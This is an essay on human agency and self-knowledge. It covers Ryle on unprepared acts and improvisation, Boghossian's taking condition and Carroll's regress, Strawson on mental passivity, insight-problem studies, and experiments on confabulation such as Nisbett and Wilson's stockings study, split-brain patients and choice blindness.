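Suppose a guest complains that her train was late, and Tom replies, "It wasn't late, it was early for tomorrow." The words came to him without planning, and he may honestly say that he wasn't trying to be funny. But he paused before "early", and now he is looking round the table. If nobody laughs, he will probably say it again a little louder. He evidently wants a laugh and will mind if he doesn't get one. Mara hadn't noticed her own pun, so she would not have minded if nobody else had noticed it.

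Alternatively, the remark may have occurred to Tom a moment before he spoke, and surprised him then. In that case he was surprised by a thought, and saying it aloud was an ordinary intentional act. The two can come so close together that he couldn't later tell whether there had been a gap.

Ryle's description of a man who is "surprised to find what he has done" fits Mara better than Tom. But Ryle calls the remark a witticism, and we do not usually consider someone witty for making a pun by accident. He seems to have combined features of two different people.

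His use of "unprepared" causes a similar difficulty. A few pages after the joker, Ryle discusses what he calls unstudied talk, in which people say the first thing that comes to their lips. Someone struggling with a knotted shoelace grumbles at it without choosing his words, and people talk like this for a good part of the day. Ryle calls this talk "unprepared" too, but he says that speakers are seldom surprised by what they say. If being unprepared meant not knowing what one was doing, people would not know what they were doing in most of their conversations.

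He must therefore be using "unprepared" in two senses. It can mean that the speaker has not composed a remark beforehand, or that she is not ready for what she is doing. Like the man with the shoelace, Tom had not composed his remark, but it doesn't follow that he wasn't ready to make a joke.

### The practised improviser

A comedian asks her audience to name a job and a place, and people shout "dentist" and "submarine". She starts talking without knowing what her first joke will be, and it surprises her so much that she laughs before the audience does. Yet she knows throughout that she is making jokes, because that is what she came on stage to do.

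A speaker who is trying to be funny may be surprised by her own joke in the way Ryle's reasoner is surprised, only by what his conclusion turns out to be. So an unpremeditated joke can fall on either side of Ryle's contrast between knowing what one is doing and being surprised by what one has done. Whether the speaker was trying to be funny matters more than whether her words surprise her.

Ryle came close to this view in *Improvisation*, an essay he published in 1976, the year he died. He treats improvisation as a part of nearly all intelligent activity. No situation is quite like an earlier one, so anyone who has her wits about her must fit what she has learned to something new. Ryle calls this pitting an acquired skill against "unprogrammed opportunity, obstacle or hazard". To think about the present case, a person must draw on what she has learned and do more than repeat it. By this standard,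 the mountaineer on the icy rocks and anyone holding a conversation are improvising. They can't say in advance exactly what they will do, but it would be absurd to conclude that they don't know what they are doing.

Krueger and Salice distinguish two kinds of improvisation by the agent's goal. In *expert* improvisation, which they think is most common in the arts, the person sets out to improvise. In *inexpert* improvisation, the person has some other goal and doesn't know how to reach it. Someone with a blocked tap and no knowledge of plumbing may fiddle with it, watch a few videos and make a wrench out of duct tape. She succeeds if the tap works, whereas a jazz musician has to meet the standards of jazz. A good improvisation in free jazz might be a poor one in ballet.

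The distinction does not depend on talent. Krueger and Salice imagine an academic called Pam who agrees to join an improvised dance session for the first time. She has no idea how to do it, but she knows she is improvising, because that is what she agreed to do. The person mending the tap may not think of herself as improvising, though she knows she is trying to mend it.

Tom fits neither description, because he had not set out to improvise and was not struggling towards some other goal. Krueger and Salice's account begins with prior intentions, and Tom had none. He is more like the tennis player, who uses her skill when she sees an opening. Unlike Mara, he had an intention in action, but it would be hard to say exactly when he formed it.

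Velleman later used improvised theatre as a model of acting for reasons in general. According to a review of his 2009 book *How We Get Along* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he thinks that people improvise together successfully when each of them is authentic, and that an authentic person portrays himself knowingly. For Velleman, then, improvisers understand what they are doing even while they are making it up.

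### Three kinds of surprise

When people say "I surprised myself", they may be surprised that they acted at all, at what they did, or at how well it came out.

Suppose a shy man has promised himself to keep quiet at a public meeting, but stands up and objects to the new car park. He can hardly believe that he is on his feet, but he knows that he is objecting. He had wrongly predicted that he would stay in his seat, but his knowledge of what he is doing does not depend on that prediction. The man in O'Shaughnessy's example is surprised in another way, because he discovers that his tongue has been moving for some time. "I can't believe I'm doing this" and "Was I doing that?" both express surprise at one's own action, but only the second implies that one did not know one was doing it.

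Surprise at what one has done also comes in two kinds. Mara realizes that her remark was a pun only after she has made it, so she did not know she was making a pun as she spoke. The comedian could not have told anyone beforehand what her joke would be, but by the last few words she usually knows how it will end, or she could not pause in the right place. She is surprised by what occurred to her, but she may still know what she is saying as she says it. In general, surprise shows that someone was ignorant of her act only when she has learned something that was already true of it.

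Surprise at how well an act turned out implies much less. A beginner who holes a long putt may shriek with delight. Like Pujols at bat, she probably did not know she would succeed, but she knew that she was putting and where she wanted the ball to go. Tom may likewise have expected a smile and got a roar of laughter. If Ryle's joker was surprised only by how good his joke was, he is not an example of someone who did not know what he was doing.

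### Whether a surprising act is still one's own

Velleman says of the quarrel that he might come to think "it was my resentment speaking, not I". His desires caused a decision and the decision caused his words, but he feels that he took no part in either. He concludes that if beliefs and desires can cause behaviour without the agent taking part, then Davidson's theory has left the agent out, and something else in the mind must play the agent's role.

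Harry Frankfurt suggested that people take part in an act when they *identify* with the desire that moves them, which they do when they want it to move them. But someone can feel just as detached from this further want. Velleman proposes that the desire to act in accordance with reasons, or to do what makes sense to oneself, plays the agent's role. He thinks a person could not suppress that desire without ceasing to be an agent. Speaks objects that Velleman treats two desires as one. Perhaps nobody can act without wanting to act for *some* reason, but that desire does not help anyone choose between reasons. The desire to act for the *best* reason would help, but people can lose it and still be agents.

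The quarrel itself raises a more direct problem for Velleman. Each of the man's sharp replies made sense to him at the time as a response to someone irritating. His desire to make sense of himself was therefore active that evening, but it was satisfied with an explanation that left out most of what was going on.

Jennifer Hornsby argues in *Agency and Alienation* that Velleman created the difficulty himself. If we describe what happens only as mental states causing bodily movements, we have left the person out of the description, so we cannot expect to find her in it. An action is somebody's doing something, so anyone who picks out an action normally picks out an agent too. Hornsby says that a person who raises her arm intentionally is exercising her capacity to raise it at will. She contrasts this with anarchic hand syndrome, a rare result of brain injury in which a person's hand moves against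 her will. Someone with this condition can truthfully say that she did not make those movements.

The man in the quarrel cannot say that about his words, because he was using his ability to speak and his knowledge of what would hurt his friend. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes several levels of action, from unconscious or involuntary behaviour, through the purposeful activity of a spider, to the "full-blooded" agency that interested Frankfurt. The man's outburst may have fallen short of the highest level, but it was well above the level of the spider's activity.

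Mara's pun was her own act too, since she spoke the sentence and meant it. We give her less credit for it than we give Tom for his joke, because she was not using any ability to be funny. Ryle's crossword solver does get credit for his anagrams, because he has a knack for them, even if he cannot explain it. Blame works a little differently, since someone who calls his new wife by his old wife's name will apologise for the slip although he did not intend it. She will blame him more if she thinks he used the name on purpose.

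If the man in the quarrel phones his friend the next morning and says it was his resentment speaking, he may be telling the truth about why he was so harsh. But he is also apologising, and he would have nothing to apologise for if someone else had said those things.

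## What a person knows while reasoning to a conclusion

A person following an argument usually knows what he is doing while he does it, unlike the man who quarrelled with his friend and worked out only afterwards what he had been doing. Ryle points out that even if the conclusion surprises him, he knew that he was trying to reach one.

The boy in Ryle's example who can only just do a sum also expects to reach an answer, but he probably can't yet say why he takes each step. Ryle notes that many boys can do long division without being able to describe or justify what they do. A teacher can still find out whether a boy can divide by setting him twenty varied sums. She needs fewer if she watches how he works, and fewer still if he can explain his steps.

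Ryle still counts such a boy as alive to what he is doing. But if the boy can't say why one line follows from the line above, it is not obvious what makes this reasoning rather than a series of numbers that happen to occur to him in the right order.

### Taking one thing to support another

In *Against the Taking Condition*, McHugh and Way (2016) describe someone who has mislaid her keys. She believes they are in either her bag or her jacket, and that they are not in her jacket, so she concludes they are in her bag.

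Suppose Ines's sister Rosa has also lost her keys and starts from the same two beliefs. Thinking of her jacket reminds Rosa of her bag, because she bought them on the same day, and she suddenly feels sure that the keys are in the bag. Both sisters had the same three beliefs in the same order, and for both, the first two helped cause the third. But Ines inferred where her keys are, while Rosa moved from one thought to another by association.

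The philosopher Paul Boghossian explains the difference with what he calls the *taking condition*. According to Boghossian (2012), in *What is inference?*, a person who infers must:

1. take the premises to support the conclusion, and
2. draw the conclusion because of this.

Rosa does not meet the first requirement. She would meet it, and not the second, if she noticed that her two beliefs implied that the keys were in the bag but believed the keys were there only because a fortune-teller had told her so.

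Association can be less haphazard than Rosa's. Boghossian (2018), in *Delimiting the Boundaries of Inference*, imagines a depressive who always thinks of the suffering in the world when he notices that he is having fun. The second thought depends on the content of the first, but he doesn't believe in the suffering on the basis of the fun. Hilary Kornblith finds reasoning wherever mental states interact on the basis of their content. His example is the piping plover, a bird that feigns a broken wing to lure predators from its nest but stops doing so for an animal it has learned is harmless. Boghossian objects that by this standard the depressive would be reasoning too.

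Most inferences are quicker than the taking condition makes them sound. A man wakes up, remembers that it rained in the night and concludes that the streets are wet, without stopping to ask what the rain is evidence for. Boghossian replies that the man takes his premises to support his conclusion *tacitly*, much as someone who has owned a phone for a while unlocks it without thinking of the instructions. One sign of this is that the man could always put "so" in front of his conclusion.

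Boghossian also allows that someone may take a conclusion to follow without knowing the principle that makes it follow. So the boy is inferring if he sees that each line of his sum has to follow from the one above, even if he can't say why. But if he brings down the next figure only because his teacher told him that this comes next, he is trusting the method and does not take one line to support another. He could still keep his place and say what he was doing, so a person can know that he is doing a sum without meeting the taking condition at every step.

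### The tortoise who would not draw the conclusion

The condition runs into a puzzle that the author of *Alice in Wonderland* published as a short dialogue, Lewis Carroll's *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (1895). A tortoise accepts the premises of a simple argument, refuses to accept the conclusion, and challenges Achilles to force him to by logic. If they had been discussing Ines's keys, the argument would have been:

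- **A:** The keys are in the bag or the jacket.
- **B:** They are not in the jacket.
- **Z:** They are in the bag.

The tortoise accepts A and B but does not yet accept that Z must be true if they are. Achilles asks him to accept this as a further premise, C: *if A and B are true, Z is true*. The tortoise accepts C but still does not accept Z, because he has not yet accepted D: *if A, B and C are true, Z is true*. However many premises Achilles adds, the tortoise can ask for another.

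If Ines takes A and B to support Z by having a further belief, that belief looks very much like C. She must then take A, B and C together to support Z, which requires yet another belief, and so on without end, so she never reaches her conclusion. Marcus, in *Inference as Consciousness of Necessity*, stresses that it makes no difference whether we call the addition a premise. If Ines has to appreciate one connection before she can draw her conclusion, she apparently has to appreciate another connection between that one and the conclusion.

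McHugh and Way argue that even if C is a rule for Ines to follow rather than a premise for her to reason from, accepting it is not enough. She also has to recognise that it applies to her case, and if she needs an inference to recognise this, the regress starts again.

Boghossian used to think such regresses could not be stopped, but he now believes he can stop them at both ends. On his view, Ines does not have to infer that her premises support her conclusion, because it simply strikes her that whenever premises like these are true, the conclusion must be true too. *Inferential Seemings* develops a similar idea, on which a person can take premises to support a conclusion just by having them seem to support it. Ines also does not need another inference to get from her impression to her conclusion. Boghossian compares her to a tennis player who intends to play a backhand if the ball comes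 to his left and a forehand if it comes to his right. When it comes to his left, he plays a backhand without first reasoning that he should.

McHugh and Way do not see how an intuition could get anyone to draw a conclusion, unless it supplied an extra premise or set off more reasoning. The tennis player has an intention, and intentions move people to act, whereas the tortoise could have the intuition and do nothing about it. Boghossian can reply that Ines, like the tennis player and unlike the tortoise, has an aim, since he thinks anyone who infers is trying to work out what they have reason to believe.

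Marcus tries to close the gap that the tortoise exploits. He begins with contradictions. Anyone who understands "it's raining and it's not raining" already knows that it can't be true, and so needs no further belief to reject it. People do hold contradictory beliefs, but only when they fail to put them together. Marcus describes a professor who reads that her children's school has closed for the day and keeps packing their bags while fuming about it. Similarly, he thinks that someone who understands her premises, and has them in mind together, needs nothing more to draw an obvious conclusion. *Inference and the taking condition* defends a related view, that taking premises to support a conclusion is an aspect of believing them and not a separate belief.

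Marcus's account explains the case of the keys well, but it can't explain every inference in the same way. A student may understand all the axioms of geometry and still not see that a theorem follows. She needs a proof in smaller steps, and the account applies to each step.

### Reasoning without a thought about support

Other philosophers would drop the condition. Wright (2012) would do so because of the regress, and Smithies, in *Inference Without the Taking Condition*, argues that the condition can't account for all the knowledge people ordinarily think they get by inference. McHugh and Way add that young children and animals seem to reason, although they probably lack the concept of a reason. Boghossian would deny that animals reason, but he thinks that children grasp the idea of one thing following from another perhaps at three or four, when they learn to distinguish how things look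 from how they are.

Defenders of the taking condition can point out how odd it would be to reason without meeting it. Suppose a man infers from his horoscope that he will pass a test, while judging that horoscopes are no evidence about tests. Hlobil, in *Against Boghossian, Wright, and Broome on Inference*, regards this as either impossible or seriously irrational. The condition would explain why, because it would require the man to believe that his horoscope supports the conclusion, even though he judges that it doesn't.

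McHugh and Way think a weaker requirement is enough. Perhaps someone who infers need not take his premises to support his conclusion, as long as he doesn't take them *not* to. They compare someone who draws a conclusion while taking his premises not to support it with someone who believes a thing while believing there is no reason to believe it. The second case is just as odd, but the explanation can't be that every belief requires a second belief that there is reason for the first. If every belief required that, nobody could believe anything without having infinitely many beliefs.

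The difference between the sisters may then be something simpler than a thought about support. If Ines remembers that she also wore a raincoat yesterday, she will stop being sure about the bag and check the raincoat. Rosa won't, because her conviction never depended on there being only two places to look. Ines *treats* her premises as supporting her conclusion, and McHugh and Way hold that a person can do this without representing them as supporting it. Her attitude is close to the readiness Ryle describes. The boy shows the same attitude if he finds a mistake in the second line of his sum and rechecks every line below it.

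### Waiting for a thought to arrive

On Boghossian's view, people who reason know, or can come to know, why they move from one belief to the next. Ines can say why she concluded that her keys were in her bag, but she can't say in the same way why she thought of the bag and the jacket. She did not pick them from a list of all the places where keys might be.

Galen Strawson thinks this is typical of thinking. In *Mental ballistics* (2003), he argues that people do much less of their own thinking than they suppose. Once they have started a process of thought, it runs largely without their will. They can set their mind to a problem and keep their attention on it, but after that they are "waiting for content to come to mind" (Strawson, quoted in Seli, 2017, *Strawson's Case for Mental Passivity*). On this view, even a judgment or decision at the end of long deliberation is something that happens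 to a person.

The restaurant bill shows why someone might believe this. When Mara added seven and forty-two, she could not have chosen to think "forty-nine", because to choose it she would already have had to think of it.

Seli replies that Strawson sets too high a standard for an act. Strawson argues that because thinkers reach the results of their thinking only by doing something else, such as concentrating, they do not control those results. By that standard, Seli argues, people do not control their concentrating either, though Strawson counts it as an act. The same standard would be very strange outside the mind. The man at the pump poisons the household only by working the pump, but the poisoning does not just happen to him.

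The man at the pump, however, knows beforehand exactly what he is trying to bring about, whereas nobody can aim at a particular conclusion before thinking of it. In Seli's example, a person sets out to decide what to have for dinner and then thinks of pasta. She was trying to reach a decision, and did, but she was not trying to decide on pasta. So "deciding what to have for dinner" may describe something she did intentionally, while "thinking of pasta" does not. Ryle's reasoner is likewise surprised by the particular conclusion but not by reaching one, because he was aiming only to reach a conclusion.

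Boghossian has a different reason for treating inference as an act. We blame people for reasoning badly, as when we tell a child not to jump to conclusions, but not for digesting badly. Mark Richard suggests that people can be responsible for conclusions they did not actively produce. Suppose someone changes a bulb, the light still won't go on, and it occurs to her that she probably pulled a wire loose. Richard thinks an automatic process gave her this belief, but that she is responsible for whether she keeps it, much as a head of quality control is responsible for widgets she did not make.

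Boghossian objects that to decide whether to keep the belief, she has to ask whether it follows, and that she answers by explicit reasoning of her own. Strawson could reply, correctly, that this answer also has to come to her, but she can then test it, and she can choose the test. Someone who sets a question, rejects two bad answers and accepts a third has done a good deal, even if she did not choose any of the answers before they came to her.

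Strawson also appeals to his own experience, in which thoughts mostly seem to happen to him. Seli suspects that Strawson's theory influences this experience. He cites a 2014 experiment in which Lynn and colleagues had people read essays arguing against free will. Afterwards, the readers showed less *intentional binding*, the tendency to perceive a voluntary act and its result as closer together in time than they are. Some psychologists treat this tendency as a sign of feeling in control. But the experiment tested bodily acts, not thinking. Also, if a theory can make thinking feel passive, a different theory can presumably make it feel active, so how thinking feels is poor evidence for either side.

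### Getting warmer

If answers simply come to mind, a thinker may have no warning that one is near. Metcalfe and Wiebe (1987) tested this in *Intuition in insight and noninsight problem solving*. Every 15 seconds while working on a problem, subjects marked a three-centimetre line running from "cold" to "hot" to show how close they felt to the solution.

Some of the problems were routine. In the first experiment, for instance, subjects had to measure out 77 ounces of water using containers of four other sizes. The rest were puzzles that people usually solve, if at all, in a flash. In one, a prisoner's rope is only half as long as he needs to escape from a tower, so he divides it in half, ties the parts together and climbs down. (He divides it lengthwise.)

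The first experiment had 26 volunteers, 19 of whom gave usable ratings. In the second, 73 students had four minutes for each of five algebra problems and five insight problems, and 39 gave usable ratings. The ratings tended to climb gradually before people solved the routine problems, but on the insight problems they rose much less until the answer came.

Metcalfe and Wiebe measured the difference with a correlation that runs from −1 to 1. Pair each routine problem that a subject solved with each insight problem that the same subject solved, and say that a pair fits if the ratings climbed more on the routine problem. Leaving out ties:

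*G = (pairs that fit − pairs that do not) ÷ (all pairs)*

The average was .26 in the first experiment and .35 in the second, and another measure of the climb gave slightly lower figures. A value of .35 means that about two pairs in three fitted the pattern and one in three went the other way. The two kinds of problem differed on average, but many individual solutions did not follow the pattern.

The students in the second experiment also predicted how well they would do:

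| | Algebra | Insight |
|---|---|---|
| Problems they expected to solve | 73% | 59% |
| Problems they solved | 55% | 34% |
| Correlation between a student's own ranking of the problems and her success | .40 | .08 |
| Correlation between the group's success rates and her success | .60 | .77 |

They were overconfident about both kinds of problem, and they had almost no idea which of the insight problems they would solve. A student could have made a much better forecast by finding out how her classmates had done. This fits Ryle's view that people discover their own abilities much as they discover other people's.

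In an earlier study by Metcalfe, the ratings rose by no more than one point on a ten-point scale before 78 per cent of correct answers to puzzles and anagrams. They rose more gradually before wrong answers, so a feeling of steady progress could be a sign of an impending error.

Metcalfe and Wiebe had left out puzzles that earlier subjects described as a grind, which made it more likely that solutions to the remaining ones would seem to come suddenly. They also proposed defining an insight problem, for a given person, as one they solve without first feeling closer to the answer. If we accept that definition, insight comes without warning by definition, and this is no longer a discovery.

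The algebra students may have known how close they were to the solution because they knew the method. Someone solving an equation for *x* can see that she still has to collect the terms and divide, so she can estimate how many steps are left. The rope puzzle has no such series of steps. If this explanation is right, the students' rising ratings show that they understood algebra, but are weak evidence about whether they could observe their own thinking.

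Later researchers let people say whether a solution had come as an insight. In *Intuitive Feelings of Warmth and Confidence in Insight and Noninsight Problem Solving* (2016), 51 people tried to work out how magic tricks were done. The solutions they called insights were more often correct, and people were more confident in them. They were also more likely to repeat a wrong solution later if they had called it an insight. But their warmth ratings were no different before insights than before other solutions, so people do not always get less warning of what they call an insight.

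The feeling that comes with the answer may be more informative. Laukkonen, Schooler and Tangen (2018) found that the more intense the experience of insight, the more likely the solution was to be correct, and they report that at least six studies have reproduced the basic result. Ryle remarked that we would credit someone with understanding an argument if he could answer every question about it, even if he reported no "click" of comprehension. The click can still be evidence of understanding, though Ryle was right that it is not the test.

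### A shortcut that children used before they reported it

A problem such as 18 + 5 − 5 needs no arithmetic, because the fives cancel out. In *Conscious and unconscious strategy discoveries*, Siegler and Stern (1998) studied how children find this shortcut. They tested 39 German second-graders and followed the 31 who did not use it in the first session. The children had weekly sessions for eight weeks. In four of the sessions, half the children got only problems that the shortcut could solve, while the others got an equal mixture of these and ordinary problems such as 18 + 5 − 7.

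The experimenters timed and filmed the child, and after each problem they asked how she had solved it. If she answered within four seconds, showed no sign of calculating and said she had not calculated, they recorded that she had used the shortcut knowingly. If she was just as quick but said she had added and subtracted the numbers, they recorded an "unconscious shortcut".

Siegler (2006), in *From Unconscious to Conscious Insights*, reports that almost 90 per cent of the children first used the shortcut without reporting it. They had averaged 12 seconds on each of the three problems before that, but took less than three seconds when they first used the shortcut. Among children given only problems that the shortcut could solve, Siegler and Stern found that 80 per cent reported it within five problems of first using it. A week later, most of that group began by calculating again and had to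 rediscover the shortcut.

The times make it very unlikely that the children had done the arithmetic they described. It is less certain that they were unaware of the shortcut. A seven-year-old may notice that the fives cancel and still say "I added them and took them away", because that is what children are supposed to do in arithmetic lessons. Most soon described the shortcut, so they could evidently put it into words, but they may have needed a few successes before they dared to admit using it. In either case, a child gave a false account of a step she had taken a few seconds earlier.

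A child who could report the shortcut knew which step she was taking but, like Ryle's boy, did not necessarily know what justified it. When the experimenters set new, similar-looking problems in the last session, the children who had practised only on shortcut problems were more likely than the others to use the shortcut where it gave the wrong answer, as it would with 18 + 5 + 5.

Siegler and Roberto Araya later wrote a computer program that reproduced the children's behaviour, and it suggests a different interpretation. Siegler and Stern had distinguished five strategies, but the program has only two, calculating and the shortcut. The other three patterns appear when the shortcut interrupts a calculation at an earlier and earlier point. The "unconscious" shortcut is therefore the same procedure as the conscious one. The program can report a strategy only when a certain quantity passes a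 threshold:

*number of uses × average time taken*

Suppose the threshold is 10. A calculation that takes 12 seconds passes it on the first use, but a shortcut that takes three seconds has to be used four times to pass the threshold. In 50 runs, the program always found the shortcut, and in 81 per cent of them it used it at some point without reporting it. The sudden drop in solution times came from gradual shifts in what the program attended to. But Siegler and Araya chose these mechanisms to reproduce the children's results, so the program shows only that children could work this way.

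### What Ines can say about finding her keys

If someone asks Ines what she was trying to work out, she can say she was wondering where her keys were. She had set herself this question, and she used it to tell when she had finished. Even people who made no progress on the prisoner's rope problem could have said what they were trying to explain.

She can also give her premises, though she may not have put them into words at the time. The man who chose his shoes probably never said to himself, "If it rained last night, the streets are wet," but he supplies this premise when asked. Schooler, Ohlsson and Brooks quote Einstein as saying that he very rarely thought in words, and might try to put a thought into words afterwards. A person may have relied on a premise that they only formulate later. If the man would have chosen other shoes had he learned that the street had a roof, he was relying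 on the belief that rain makes the street wet.

Her account of the steps is more open to error. Ines has only one step to remember, and she can check it against the premises, which lead only to the bag. The children had two ways of getting to eighteen, and both gave the right answer, so they could not tell from the answer that they had described the wrong one.

People usually do not know why a step in their reasoning came to mind. Ines may have thought of her jacket because it was hanging in front of her, or because she found her keys there last week, and she would have to guess which. If she says "because it was one of the two places they could be", she gives a reason for looking there but does not explain why the jacket occurred to her. The chemist August Kekulé is said to have seen the ring structure of benzene in a dream about snakes. He could defend the structure with chemical evidence,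 which would have been just as good without the dream.

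## How people explain their acts afterwards, and how accurate they are

A week after the dinner, Mara said she had checked the bill because she never trusted the restaurant, and had made her joke to cheer everyone up. By then she had to rely on what she remembered, what she had said at the time, and what she believed about why people check bills and make jokes.

### Memory, unguarded remarks and general beliefs

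Ryle thinks people keep "some sort of log" of what occupies them, so they can usually say what they have just been hearing, picturing or saying. They don't keep it by constantly looking back, which would lead to the same kind of regress as constant self-monitoring. The log can be wrong, since people can be careless or biased even about what happened a moment ago.

Ryle thinks that part of what people call introspection is retrospection. A man catches himself daydreaming only after the daydream has started, just as he may catch himself scratching. But he may vividly remember yesterday's twinge and still be unable to say whether it was compassion or guilt. "Chronicles are not explanatory of what they record," Ryle writes. Mara may remember that a friend muttered about the prices and that she then picked up the bill, but this doesn't tell her that she picked it up *because* of the muttering.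 She would have more evidence if she had thought at the time, "He's right, I'd better check," since she could then remember that thought too.

Mara could also recall what she said. Ryle treats people's spontaneous remarks as the main evidence of their frame of mind. A lorry driver who urgently asks the way to London shows that he is anxious to find it, although he is asking about the road, not describing himself. If Mara said "They always try something here" as she reached for the bill, the remark is good evidence that she distrusted the restaurant, and her friends can use it just as well as she can.

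A person's explanation of her act a week later is weaker evidence than what she said at the time, because by then somebody has asked her to account for herself. Ryle notes that when people guard what they say, a listener has to work out what they would otherwise have said and why they are being careful. He adds that we often can't tell whether we are being guarded, even in what we tell ourselves.

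Mara's joke had no purpose, so she can't find one in her memory or her own remarks. But she knows that people often joke to cheer up their friends, and she uses this belief to explain the joke. Such general beliefs are often true, and anyone explaining an act has to use some of them. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people rely on them far more than they realise.

### Four pairs of stockings

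Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, describe a supposed consumer survey in which 52 passers-by judged which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. When the interviewer asked them to explain their choice, nobody mentioned position. When asked directly whether position could have affected them, virtually everyone said no, usually with a worried glance.

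In another experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words such as "ocean–moon" and later had to name a detergent. The experimenters expected this pair to make them think of Tide. Eight such cues doubled the average proportion of students who gave the expected answer, from 10 to 20 per cent. Nearly all the students could still remember the pairs, but almost never mentioned them when asked to explain their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, that their mother used it, or that they liked the box.

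It is hard to say which of these students were wrong. Suppose 20 of 100 students who learned "ocean–moon" say "Tide", compared with 10 of 100 who did not learn the pair. About 10 of the 20 would have said "Tide" anyway, and nobody can tell which 10. For one of them, "My mother uses it" may be the correct explanation. It may also be partly correct for a student whom the words did influence, if they made him think of Tide only because he had seen it at home. Nisbett and Wilson accept that their subjects may often have been right that something else mattered more.

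People also made the opposite mistake. Some students watched a documentary while a power saw ran in the hall outside, and 55 per cent of them said the noise had lowered at least one of their ratings of the film. But their ratings were no lower than those of students who had watched it without the noise.

Nisbett and Wilson think that when people explain their own behaviour, they mostly judge which causes are plausible. A man who says he enjoyed a party because he liked the people there may only have asked himself why people enjoy parties, then checked that the people he most dislikes weren't there. The noise of a power saw seems a good reason to dislike a film, but it seems absurd to prefer a pair of stockings because they were on the right.

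If they are correct, someone who wasn't at the party should be able to explain the man's enjoyment about as well as he can. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this idea by giving women the file of an applicant for a job at a crisis centre. They varied five things, including whether the applicant was attractive, whether she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk, and whether the reader expected to meet her. The readers rated the applicant on four qualities and said how much each of the five things had affected each rating. Other people, who had not seen a file, guessed what the effects would be. In the table, 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none:

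| Quality rated | Readers' reports compared with the real effects | Readers' reports compared with outsiders' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | .94 | .99 |
| Likability | −.31 | .89 |
| Sympathy | .14 | .84 |
| Flexibility | .11 | .77 |

The readers were right about what had affected their ratings of intelligence, but the outsiders were just as accurate. On the other three qualities the readers were mostly wrong, but they still agreed with the outsiders. Nisbett and Wilson conclude that both groups were applying the same general beliefs, and propose counting someone as aware of an influence only if she can report it more accurately than an outsider could.

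This is a sensible test, but the experiment applied it only to averages. Suppose the spilled coffee makes one reader like the applicant more and another like the applicant less, by the same amount, and both accurately report their own reaction. The average effect is zero, so an outsider who guesses that the coffee has no effect will match the average exactly, although he is wrong about both readers. Critics who reanalysed the results found clear evidence that the readers had some knowledge of what had influenced them.

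Nisbett and Wilson also say they chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, so their results can't show how often people are wrong in general. But they weren't very good at choosing such situations, since they predicted the real influences no more accurately than their subjects reported them.

### What the shoppers could have known

In a 2014 review, the psychologists Ben Newell and David Shanks argue that the shoppers may have been right to deny that they chose by position. People tend to look along a row and compare each item with the ones before it, and they may come to favour the last. If so, seeing the right-hand pair last helped make it seem the best to a shopper, and she chose it because it seemed the best. Nisbett and Wilson had themselves suggested that shoppers might habitually hold off choosing what they see first.

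On this interpretation, the shopper knew she was choosing the stockings for their quality. She did not know what had led her to think this pair was better, and if she praised its finer knit, that difference didn't exist. So Newell and Shanks have a good defence of her account of her reason for choosing the pair, but not of her account of what caused her to judge it better.

Newell and Shanks also set out how researchers should test whether people are aware of an influence. Researchers should ask about the information that really guided the choice, ask as soon as possible, help people remember as much as they can, and make sure they are not answering to please the experimenter or avoid embarrassment. Newell and Shanks think much of the best-known evidence for unconscious influences fails at least one of these requirements. The question about position probably failed the last one, as Nisbett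 and Wilson acknowledge, because a shopper who said yes would have looked silly.

Psychologists have seldom tested directly how accurately people explain their own acts. In *Are people aware of biases in their judgment and decision-making?*, Morris, Perlmutter and colleagues point out that researchers often assume, without checking, that people are unaware of their biases. *Quantifying accuracy and bias in motive introspection* (2023) similarly complains that scientists cite doubts about introspection into motives more often than they test them.

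### A shovel for the chicken shed

Experimenters can be more confident about what caused an act when they prompted the act themselves. Surgeons sometimes treat severe epilepsy by cutting the main bundle of nerve fibres between the two halves of the brain. If a patient who has had this operation looks straight ahead, a picture flashed on the left reaches only the right half of the brain, and a picture flashed on the right reaches only the left half. In most people the left half controls speech, so an experimenter can prompt an act through the right half alone and then ask the patient to explain it.

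In the 1970s, Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed a patient known as P.S. a snowy scene on the left and a chicken's claw on the right. They asked him to point to pictures that went with what he had seen. His right hand pointed to a chicken and his left hand to a shovel. When they asked him why, he said the claw went with the chicken, and you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. The shovel presumably went with the snow, but the half of his brain that controlled speech had received no information about the snow. In a similar test, the half that did not control speech received the instruction to walk. The patient got up and, when asked where he was going, said he was going to get a Coke.

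P.S. could have said that he had no idea why he had pointed to the shovel, but strikingly, he didn't. The operation, however, had cut off his power of speech from information normally available to it. That he invented an explanation without this information doesn't show that people invent explanations when they have it. The experiment shows how readily a person can explain an act while completely ignorant of its cause, but not how often people with intact brains are as ignorant as P.S. was.

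### Reasons for choosing the other face

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome in a simple decision*, got people with intact brains to explain choices they had not made. They showed each of 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women and asked them to point to the more attractive face in each pair. After some choices, the experimenter handed over the chosen photograph and asked why the person had chosen it. On three of these occasions, he used a conjuring trick to hand over the rejected one instead.

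People noticed the switch at once in only 46 of 354 trials, or 13 per cent. The figure rises to 26 per cent at most, counting everyone who said afterwards that they had suspected something. It made no difference whether the two faces were fairly alike or very different. Johansson and his colleagues call this failure to notice *choice blindness*.

Most people then explained the choice they had not made. Independent raters, who didn't know which photographs the experimenter had switched, found these explanations just as emotional, detailed and confident as explanations of real choices. Some could not have been true, as when a man who had chosen a blonde woman said he liked her dark hair. Others fitted only the original choice. Someone holding a photograph of a solemn woman might say he had picked her because she smiled, so he evidently remembered something about his real choice.

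Choice blindness experiments have a clear advantage over the older ones because they can show that an individual's explanation is wrong. A person who chose a blonde woman cannot have chosen her for her dark hair. In the older experiments researchers could only compare groups, so the student who explained naming Tide by saying that his mother used it may have been right. Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, present choice blindness as a way of continuing Nisbett and Wilson's work. They thought psychologists had cited that work a great deal without building a research programme on it.

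Johansson and colleagues also raise the more radical possibility that, if people explain a choice they never made in the same way as one they did make, they may be making up both explanations. The similarity does not show this, just as a good forgery's resemblance to a genuine banknote is no reason to think that most banknotes are forged. But the similarity does mean that we cannot identify a confabulation by how confident or detailed it sounds.

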